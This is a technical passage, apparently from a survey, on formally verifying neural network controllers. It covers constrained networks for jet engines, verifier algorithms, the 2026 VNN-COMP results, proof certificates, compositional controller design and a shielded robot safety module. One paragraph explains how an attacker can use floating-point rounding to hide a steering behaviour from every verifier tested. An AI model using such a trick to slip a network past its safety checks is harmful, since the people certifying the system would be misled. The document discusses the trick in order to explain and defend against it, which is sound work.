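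In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied SCANN and the lifecycle to a jet engine. A major hazard in jet engines is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. Kurd and Kelly tested SCANN on a simulated engine and reported that it could adapt as the engine wore and cost less to run than conventional approaches. They also argued that the constraints would support certification for highly critical roles. The study demonstrated that a constrained network could control a simulated engine, but a simulation cannot establish the claim about certification.

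Kurd, Kelly and colleagues at York and Oxford were more cautious in a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*. They pointed out that SCANN's bounds stay fixed while the situation can change. In normal flight the controllers aim for a surge margin (the engine's distance from surging) of 6.6 per cent, but a margin of 1 per cent may be acceptable if the pilot needs full thrust to avoid a collision. Bounds designed for normal flight could then prevent the safest action. Kurd and colleagues also said that safety engineers could not practically work out such bounds for controllers with several inputs. This is a serious limitation, since the highway network that Cheng and colleagues verified has 84 inputs.

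### The argument for readable networks

The York group's reasons for preferring readable networks form an argument in four steps:

1. Highly critical uses require evidence from analysis as well as from testing.
2. Black-box methods cannot supply that analysis.
3. An ordinary network scatters its function over its weights in a way that people cannot read.
4. Highly critical uses therefore require networks with readable parts.

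The British defence standard behind the first step dates from 1996, but the permitted failure rates are still too low for testing alone.

Black-box methods also fall short. Tests give no evidence about the inputs between them unless something limits how fast the output can change. Suppose an engineer knew that the command of the toy steering network never changes by more than 40 degrees per metre. No position in the range is more than 2.5 centimetres from one of the eleven tests, so the command could differ from the nearest test result by at most 1 degree. The tests would then prove that the command is always $-1$ or lower. But the spike rises at 198 degrees per metre, and the engineer would have to look at the weights to learn that. An external limiter is an exception because it caps the command whatever the network does.

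Ordinary networks may be more readable than they seemed in 2003. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an analysis by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who estimates that about 70 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A proof about every input would need that guarantee if it relied on the neuron's meaning.

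The last step would not follow even if ordinary networks were completely unreadable. The first two steps show that engineers need an analysis that uses the network's internals, but not that they have to understand those internals. Kurd and Kelly did not distinguish between using and understanding the internals when they asked for a "white-box view". The three-neuron network above has no readable parts, yet a few multiplications were enough to prove that it meets its requirement. Thrun had proved rules about such networks before the York group began. Modern verifiers do the same for larger ones, and the bound of 3 metres per second on the highway network's sideways speed did not depend on what any of its neurons meant.

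Readable parts also don't necessarily make a proof easier. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of ruling violations out can take exponentially long in the worst case. Wurm's proof converts a logic puzzle into a network. Each neuron in the main hidden layers represents a statement in the puzzle or a clause combining several statements, and the output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The network is readable, but proving that its output stays below 1 is as hard as proving that the puzzle has no solution. SCANN's bounds are easy to prove because its output is a weighted average, and the calculation would work even if nobody could read the rules.

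The York group's argument was stronger at the time. Thrun's method needed many runs of a computationally intensive calculation, and its robot network had only five hidden neurons. Engineers could reasonably conclude that they had to change the network to make it analysable. Hybrid networks were also meant to help analysts find hazards, which a verifier does not do by itself.

### Diagnosis, repair and unlisted hazards

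When a property fails, a verifier can return an input that violates it, such as 1.23 metres for the toy steering network. This input shows that there is a fault, but not its extent or cause. An analyst can learn both by seeing that three of the four neurons combine to form a spike. Similarly, a single test in which a car brakes for a distant object might look like a sensor glitch, but the extracted rule describes when the car will do so again.

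A readable part is also easier to repair. In the braking neuron, lowering the weight for a wet road from 1 to 0.4 reduces the sum for a distant object to at most 4.4, which is below the threshold. The sum for an object that is ahead and near is still at least 5. This removes the unwanted rule, so the neuron now does exactly what the experts' original rule requires. If engineers couldn't read the neuron, they would probably retrain the network on examples of the fault, which could change its behaviour elsewhere. Even a targeted repair can have side effects in a large network, because many later neurons may use the same value, so engineers would have to run the verifier again.

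The greatest advantage of readability is that it can reveal hazards nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a technique for visualising what the neurons of an image classifier jointly represent. The researchers used it to see how the network distinguishes frying pans from woks. As expected, the network relied on features such as a wok's rounder, deeper shape, but it also treated noodles as evidence for a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45 per cent of the time. Some other attacks that people designed from such observations succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time. A hazard analyst is unlikely to have thought of noodles, so a verifier would have had no property to check.

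The 45 per cent figure also shows that a plausible interpretation can be a poor guide to what the network will do with a particular image. Extracted rules, too, may be untrue of the network, because many extraction methods use randomness and approximations, as Wurm notes. To address this, Thrun suggested training a decision tree on the same data as the network, treating the tree's rules as guesses, and using validity interval analysis to find out which of them hold for the network.

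## Proving that a network satisfies a property

Like Thrun's validity interval analysis, modern verifiers start by assuming that some input breaks the rule. If $X$ is the property's set of inputs and $Y$ its set of permitted outputs, the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input $x$ such that

$$x \in X \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \notin Y$$

A verifier can disprove a property by finding a counterexample or prove it by showing that none exists. It may also stop without an answer because it has run out of time or its method is too coarse.

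A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time and memory, it always decides whether a property holds. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so the difficulty is in giving useful answers while remaining sound.

Many verifiers begin with a quick search for a counterexample. The verifier picks an input from $X$, calculates which small change would move the output closest to the forbidden outputs, makes that change and repeats. This resembles training, except that the verifier adjusts the input instead of the weights. If the search fails, the verifier attempts a proof.

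A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to compare the methods of proof:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$ and the output $y$ must be at most 1.5. Here $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1 and the property holds. A verifier has to prove this from the weights.

### Exact encodings

A ReLU unit has two states: it is off and outputs zero, or it is on and passes its input through unchanged. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values meeting a list of logical conditions, can therefore work with an exact description of the network:

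$$(x \le 0 \text{ and } h_1 = 0) \;\text{ or }\; (x \ge 0 \text{ and } h_1 = x)$$
$$(x \ge 0 \text{ and } h_2 = 0) \;\text{ or }\; (x \le 0 \text{ and } h_2 = -x)$$

The remaining conditions are $-1 \le x \le 1$, $y = h_1 + h_2$ and the violation, $y > 1.5$. The solver chooses a state for each unit and checks whether the resulting linear conditions have a solution. If only one unit is on, $y$ equals $x$ (for $h_1$) or $-x$ (for $h_2$), so it cannot exceed 1. If both are on or both are off, $x$ must be 0, and so is $y$. All four combinations contradict $y > 1.5$, so there is no counterexample. In larger networks, solvers save work by recording which pairs of states are incompatible and can then skip every combination that contains such a pair. Reluplex, introduced in 2017 and tried on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, is a solver of this kind.

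Mixed-integer programming turns the search into a maximisation. The solver looks for the highest $y$ that satisfies a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the first unit, a variable $a$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

$$h_1 \ge 0, \qquad h_1 \ge x, \qquad h_1 \le a, \qquad h_1 \le x + 1 - a$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h_1 = x$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h_1 = 0$. The second unit gets the same inequalities with $-x$ in place of $x$ and its own on-off variable. The solver then finds that the maximum of $h_1 + h_2$ is 1, which is below 1.5.

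Both encodings describe the network exactly, but a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is more than $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

### Bounds on the output

Calculating an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and perhaps others, takes less computation. If every output in the set is permitted, the property holds. If some are forbidden, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce them.

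Interval bound propagation gives each unit a lowest and a highest possible value, layer by layer. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, the program multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of its unit and each negative weight by the lowest. The proof about the three-neuron steering network used this method. In the one-input example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This is inconclusive because 2 is more than 1.5. An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 and $-1$ at the same time, but the intervals don't record how the values of the two units are related.

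Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit with straight lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, its graph lies below the line that joins its two endpoints:

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding the two gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

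This proves the property. The method is called a relaxation because the same bounds follow from the mixed-integer program when the constraint on $a$ is relaxed to allow any value between 0 and 1.

In a deeper network, the program works backward from the output, replacing the units in each layer with lines until it has an upper bound that is linear in the inputs. The highest value of this bound over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. Units with a negative weight must be replaced with a line that bounds them from below, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds, and it won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

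Relaxation can also fail. Take the toy steering network after the repair that halves its three large weights:

$$y = -2\max(0, x) + 100\max(0, x - 1.21) - 200\max(0, x - 1.23) + 100\max(0, x - 1.25)$$

The network's highest command between 1 and 1.5 metres is $-0.46$ degrees, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 52 degrees to the right, and even the best choice of linear bounds gives 22.4 degrees. The large terms almost cancel in the network, but the linear bounds do not follow the units closely enough to preserve that cancellation.

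### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier computes bounds over all of $X$, splits $X$ if they are inconclusive, and repeats this for each part. In the one-input example, a single split at $x = 0$ is enough, even with interval bounds. The first unit is off to the left of 0, and the second is off to the right. On each side the other unit is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1.

The repaired steering network also needs only one split, at 1.23 metres, if the verifier uses linear relaxation. Between 1 and 1.23, the units that bend at 1.23 and 1.25 are off. The unit that bends at 1.21 lies below a line that rises from 0 to 0.02, which gives

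$$y \le -2x + 100 \times \frac{0.02\,(x - 1)}{0.23}$$

The right-hand side is highest at $x = 1.23$, where it equals $-0.46$. The same calculation for the range from 1.23 to 1.5 also gives $-0.46$, so the command points left everywhere.

A poorly placed split slows the proof. If the program cuts the range in the middle, at 1.25, it can prove the right half immediately, but the bound for the left half is still about $+1.2$, so it has to keep splitting that half. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that verifiers of this type differ mainly in how they choose their splits and bound the parts.

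A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a unit, which is on or off. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few. A small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{3072}$ parts, so for images verifiers usually split on units. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can find its exact maximum. Branch and bound on the units is therefore complete for ReLU networks, although it may take far too long.

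### Worst-case difficulty

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Wurm showed that the complementary problem, deciding whether a network has no counterexample, is co-NP-complete.

The proof, like Wurm's, translates a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes a list of clauses true, for example "A or B or not C". Let each statement be an input that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The unit

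$$\max(0,\; x_C - x_A - x_B)$$

outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each clause, let the first output of the network be 1 minus their sum. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could cheat by taking values such as 0.5, so the second output adds up $\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ over all statements, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. An input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 is a solution to the puzzle. VNN-COMP uses networks built on this principle, with up to 100 statements, to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

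Because the problem is NP-complete, no verifier will be fast on all networks unless P = NP, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. For example, three tools each decided all 186 of the competition's problems about aircraft collision avoidance, taking at most 116 seconds per problem, although each network has 300 units. Often many units are stable, meaning they stay on or stay off for every input in $X$, so a verifier never has to split on them.

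The difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP competition every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, whose makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

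The leading tools combine linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branch and bound may not explain the whole gap in proofs.

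The following table sorts the problems by what their properties require, using the organisers' descriptions:

| What the property requires | Examples | Problems | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous output or state | Aircraft advisories, stability of a drone, limits of a power grid | 347 | 346 | 275 to 680,000 |
| Robustness: the same answer after a small or harmless change to the input | Photographs, traffic signs, reworded sentences | 2,377 | 2,171 | 4,000 to 138 million |
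| Other expected behaviour | Error limits for database look-ups, remaining life of a machine part | 337 | 336 | 33,000 to 68 million |
| Artificial tests of the verifiers, including ReluSplitter's rewritten networks | Logic puzzles, hidden counterexamples | 312 | 311 | 100 to 67 million |

Only about 10 per cent of the problems concern a hazard directly, and 70 per cent concern only robustness. The robustness figure includes 150 problems about a malware classifier that the organisers do not describe. Counting some of the other problems as only robustness is also debatable, since misreading a traffic sign can contribute to a hazard.

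The near-perfect score on hazards comes from small networks. Most have two to six inputs, such as positions and speeds, and engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of values for each input. Some properties cover a very large set of inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, for instance, the verifier has to prove that a controller's safety condition holds in every state within the system's limits.

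The networks with millions of parameters mostly process images, so engineers cannot describe a situation by giving a range for each input. Each property therefore covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, and a proof does not extend to images outside it. In one benchmark about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN decided all 18 of its problems.

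Even these limited properties can be false or too hard to prove. For networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. For six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN proved or disproved the property in 38 of 60 problems, although the organisers had chosen these problems partly for their difficulty. One way to address such limits is to cut a network between layers and verify each part, as the tool CoVeNN does.

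Engineers have also been limited by the language in which they write properties. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that compares two runs of the same network, such as a requirement that a car steer at least as hard when it is further from the centre of its lane. The new version of the format can express such properties.

### Grading unsafe outputs

All these properties divide outputs into permitted and forbidden ones. Hazard analysis makes finer distinctions, such as the four levels of severity for the Smart Eye landing aid. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) proposes using such distinctions in the proof. Engineers arrange the unsafe outputs in a hierarchy by how tolerable they are, and the verifier determines which levels the network can reach.

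This can recover some information from an inconclusive result. Suppose that in the one-input example an output above 1.5 is undesirable, but only an output above 2.5 is dangerous. Interval bounds cannot prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, but they do prove that it never exceeds 2, which rules out the dangerous level. If a property is actually false, engineers can also use the hierarchy to see how bad the violation can be and decide which faults to repair first.

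*Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* acknowledges that the grading is subjective and relies on knowledge of the particular use. An output's severity can also depend on the situation, as with the Smart Eye, so engineers would need a separate hierarchy for each set of inputs.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are large programs, and they contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early prototype called Agate gave 955, in part because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. These totals include both invalid counterexamples, which are easy to expose, and false proofs, which can lead people to put a dangerous network into service.

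False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers generally do not know the right answers, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 robustness problems about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN found only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong results on other problems.

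One benchmark tests verification tools for false proofs, using problems with planted counterexamples that are hard to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 50 such problems. Every property was false, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and another tool, CORA, reported 18.

The 2025 competition also included SobolBox, a black-box tool that infers proofs from samples. It tries many inputs, looks for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports the property as proved if these stay within the limits. Its developer describes such results as unsound. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, SobolBox reported 795 properties as proved, but 382 of those verdicts were wrong when the organisers judged counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth.

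### Proof certificates

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. Engineers then have to trust only the checker, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Researchers have already built a checker and proved it correct.

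For the one-input example, a certificate can consist of three inequalities:

$$h_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad 1.5 < h_1 + h_2$$

The first two inequalities come from the relaxation, and the third describes a violation. Adding all three cancels $x$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ and leaves $1.5 < 1$, which is impossible. In general, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality. The checker scales each inequality by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum is impossible. It must also check that the relaxation's inequalities follow from the network.

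According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time needed to check one such contradiction grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction among inequalities in $d$ variables never needs more than $d + 1$ of them. Both methods use exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check.

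The size of the whole certificate is a greater problem, because the verifier must record a contradiction for every part it creates by splitting. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and that even small networks may need a lot of memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier learned but did not need. Their best method made certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer. This makes certificates more practical, although their size can still grow exponentially.

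VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Certificates would settle cases like the 77 additional proofs claimed by ACT. They would also make it less important who or what wrote the verifier, which matters more now that an AI coding assistant can write a leading verifier.

### Real numbers and floating-point arithmetic

A correct certificate proves a property of a mathematical function, but the car runs a program that approximates that function. Computers normally store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the precision and on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which equals 1. In single precision, a common format with about seven decimal digits, the computer loses the 1 when it rounds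 the sum, and returns 0.

An attacker can use this to hide a behaviour from a verifier. Let $c$ be the result of that sum, and suppose the attacker adds the term $5\max(0, 1 - c)$ to the steering command. In exact arithmetic the term is always zero, so a proof that the command points left remains valid. In a car that computes in single precision, the term adds five degrees to the right. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find inputs for which two verifiers gave false proofs.

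Differences between machines also affect networks that nobody has tampered with. In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. In 2026, they fixed the software for checking counterexamples and required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. A tool still received its points for a counterexample whose output violated the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

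More precise calculation during verification does not close this gap, because the proof would still be about the exact function, not the program in the car. An engineer could instead verify the program with its actual precision and order of operations. That is difficult on hardware that performs many additions in parallel, because their order can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under these conditions and argue that soundness would require much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding errors have known limits.

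For many ordinary networks, a safety margin may be enough to cover rounding error. Standard error analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum for any order of addition, and the bound grows with the number and size of the terms. In the repaired steering network, single precision changes the command by less than a thousandth of a degree, while the proof leaves a margin of 0.46 degrees. With the hidden term, which involves huge numbers, the same analysis would allow an error of at least five degrees, so the engineer would know not to rely on the proof. A few test runs on the car's own computer would probably also reveal this particular trick, since it affects every input.

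## Dividing the desired function among components before training

Verifiers work best on small networks with a few physically meaningful inputs, and designers can aim for such networks by dividing the desired function among several components before training. They can divide it by region, so that each component handles part of the input space; by output, so that one component controls the brakes, for example, and another the steering; or by task, so that one component takes over from another as the situation changes. Each component is then easier to verify, but designers also have to show that the components together cover the whole function and are safe in combination.

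### Regions of the input space

Suppose two networks share the steering of a car that is between 1 and 1.5 metres to the right of its lane centre. Engineers have proved that the first steers left between 1 and 1.2 metres and that the second does so between 1.25 and 1.5 metres. Neither proof covers the command that one of the networks will still produce at 1.23 metres.

To rule out such gaps, let $s(x)$ be the rule that selects a component for the input $x$, and let $R_i$ be the region for which engineers have verified component $i$. The whole system meets the property on the input set $X$ if

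$$x \in R_{s(x)} \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Engineers have to check that every input belongs to a verified region and that the rule for selecting components never selects one outside its own region. The check is easy if the regions are boxes and the rule only compares inputs with fixed thresholds. One aircraft collision-avoidance function is divided among 45 networks in this way. If the rule and the networks use different sensors, the readings can disagree near a boundary, so engineers have to verify each network some distance beyond the boundary of its region.

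Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, build the safety condition into training. They divide a robot's possible states into cells that leave no gaps. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so they also divide the linear control rules it could contain into groups, and calculate where each group could take the robot from each cell. They exclude any cell in which every group could lead to an obstacle. For each remaining cell, they train a local network and correct its weights so that it can only contain rules from a safe group. Layers with fixed weights then select the local network for the current cell. If the mathematical model of the robot is right, this guarantees that the robot avoids the obstacles, but not that it reaches its goal. If it doesn't reach its goal, designers may need to retrain only some of the local networks.

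Designers can also train a single controller first and divide it only where verification fails. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) groups the starting states that a verifier could not prove safe and fine-tunes a separate set of weights for each group. The starting state determines the weights for the whole run, so the system never switches between sets during a run. Switching can make a system unstable even when each of its subsystems is stable, as Agarwal (2017) explains in *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems*. One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period that the system must spend in one subsystem before it switches again.

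### Outputs that share a limit

When designers divide a function by output, all the components act at once, and a limit may apply to their combined effect. Braking and cornering both use the grip of the tyres. Let $a$ be the braking and $b$ the steering, scaled so that the tyres hold only if

$$a^2 + b^2 \le 1$$

Suppose engineers have proved that the braking and steering components each never demand more than 0.8 of the available grip. Either demand is safe on its own, but if both reach 0.8 together, the car needs $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.13$ times the available grip and slides, even though both components meet their requirements. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that can reach a forbidden capability only by combining their abilities.

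The safe combinations of $a$ and $b$ form a disc, but separate limits on each form a rectangle, which has to fit inside the disc. With limits of 0.7 each, the worst combination is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.99$ from the disc's center, so any two components that respect these limits are safe together. Designers can retrain one component without rechecking the other, as long as it stays within its limit.

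This division reduces performance. On a straight road the car could use all its grip for braking, but the limit allows only 70 per cent, which makes the stopping distance 43 per cent longer. From 30 metres per second, on a road where the tyres can slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop instead of 56. An uneven division only moves the loss elsewhere. For example, a braking limit of 95 per cent leaves just 31 per cent for steering.

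Designers can recover the lost performance by letting the components communicate. If the steering component receives the current value of $a$, its limit can be $\sqrt{1 - a^2}$, which is 1 when the car is not braking and 0.8 when $a$ is 0.6. The proof must then cover the interface as well, because if braking rises from 0.6 to 0.8 just after the steering component has read the old value, the combination is again 1.13. To prevent this, either one component must decide first or the two must decide together.

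*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared budget of this kind in a simulated car and adjusts it to the road surface, because grip on the simulated snow is a quarter of that on dry road. A braking command that uses 0.7 of the budget on a dry road would need 2.8 times the whole budget on snow. A model identifies the surface from camera images, and the controller uses the result to calculate its limits. In tests on snow in which the car ahead braked hard, this controller completed every run, while a version that always assumed dry road completed half. Both versions shared the budget between braking and steering, so the difference reflects the value of knowing the grip rather than of sharing. It also shows how much the guarantee depends on the image model, which identified the surface correctly in 99.4 per cent of simulated test images.

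Components can also affect each other through the car's motion. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) handles this with a contract between two conventional controllers. If the speed stays within a set range, lane keeping guarantees that the car stays in its lane and that its sideways and turning motions stay within bounds. If those motions stay within bounds, cruise control guarantees the speed range. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove each part under an assumption that another part guarantees. The circular dependence is sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each part keeps its own for as long as the other has kept its own, because neither part can then be the first to fail.

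Their method can also adjust the commands of a black-box controller, which could be a neural network, only as much as safety requires. They give typical comfort limits of 0.3 times gravity for braking and 0.25 for sideways acceleration. Reaching both limits at once takes 0.39 times gravity, about half of what Yang and colleagues assume for a dry road. Fixed limits therefore have little effect on ordinary driving on dry roads and restrict the car mainly in emergencies.

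### Tasks and the transitions between them

Division by task suits jobs that pass through recognisable stages. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) proposes building a driving policy from elementary policies, one for each basic road pattern. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues did something similar with neural networks for a simulated model racing car in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021). The car drives between walls 1.5 metres apart and senses them only with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Its tracks have five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of either 90 or 120 degrees.

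Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. Ivanov and colleagues proved two things:

1. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
2. Every state in a segment's exit region lies in the entry region of any segment that can follow.

A car that starts in an entry region will therefore complete any track built from these segments, in any order and of any length, so nobody has to verify each track separately.

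For the second condition to hold, the car has to leave every segment with a very precise position, heading and speed. A program searched for suitable regions by simulating the car and enlarging the regions to include the states it reached. The resulting entry region was only 8 centimetres wide and required a heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged it slightly for the proof. They had to repeat the whole procedure three or four times, with different training rewards, before verification succeeded.

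Further networks use the lidar to identify which segment the car is in and select the controller. They sometimes make mistakes, for example when a corner is still out of range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore included these networks, and every controller they might select, in the proof for each segment. A wrong choice is acceptable if the car still reaches the exit region safely. This makes the result stronger, but retraining one controller can then invalidate the proofs for several segments.

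Only two controllers needed training, one for each angle of right turn. The car mirrors them for left turns and uses the 90-degree controller on straights. For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks to drive a whole track, but none completed a lap, even with 256 neurons per layer. They acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

Verification was slow despite the division. Each kind of turn required 1,000 cases, which took between 5.8 and 12.2 hours each on average. That adds up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each case occupied one core. Analysing the networks took only about 5 per cent of the time. Most of the rest went into calculating how the car could move and which wall each laser beam could hit. When the controllers received the car's exact state instead of lidar readings, each turn needed only 24 cases,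 which took less than five minutes each.

Switching also added many cases to the verification. The controller runs ten times per second, and the car travels 24 centimetres between runs, so the controller may detect a new segment only after the car has entered it. Without this delay, each turn needed 20 cases instead of 1,000.

The proof applies to a model in which the walls are the only obstacles and the wheels never slip, so it would not reveal a slide like the one in the braking and steering example.

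### A small safety module for a large model

A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language needs a much larger network than the racing car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends focusing verification of such systems on properties that contribute directly to the safety argument for the whole system. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) design the robot's controller so that only a small part of it matters for certain hazards.

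Their large Controller receives an image and an instruction, such as to go to the red circle. It outputs a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between $-1$ and $1$. A small Safety module, with two layers of 32 units, receives this vector $z$ together with readings $s$ from safety sensors, and selects the robot's action. The properties have the form

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; S(s, z) \notin A_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1, 1]^d$$

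where $S(s, z)$ is the action and $d$ is the length of the context vector. One rule for an indoor robot is that it must not move forward if the three middle lidar readings are 0.2 metres or less. The rule has to hold for every possible context vector. Where it does, the large Controller cannot cause a violation, even if it completely misreads the image.

Training does not make the Safety module obey the rules for every input. Before the robot goes into service, a program called ε-ProVe therefore divides the module's input domain into boxes. It certifies the boxes where it finds that the rules hold and keeps splitting the others, up to a limit. The boxes still uncertified at that point form the uncertified region. While the robot is running, a program called a shield allows every action in the certified region. In the uncertified region, it checks each action against the rules and replaces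 any that are unsafe.

Corsi and colleagues tested the design on a simple simulated playground, an indoor robot and an outdoor four-legged robot. They tried the indoor robot with a custom Controller and with one based on SmolVLA, an existing model for controlling robots from images and language. All figures in the table are percentages:

| Simulated robot | Input domain certified | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
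|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0.09 |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9 | 73.1 → 71.3 | 1.3 → 0 | 0.12 |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2 | 80.1 → 68.2 | 2.7 → 0 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor | 82.7 | 89.6 → 87.2 | 1.6 → 0 | 0.74 |

The offline analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The shield removed every violation and usually lowered the success rate only slightly, but with SmolVLA the rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. The custom version lost less than 2 points even though a smaller share of its input domain was certified. The size of the drop depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what it tries to do there.

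In further tests, a physical indoor robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs both with and without the shield. It collided in 27.8 per cent of runs without the shield and in none of the 18 runs with it. That is a clear improvement, but with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

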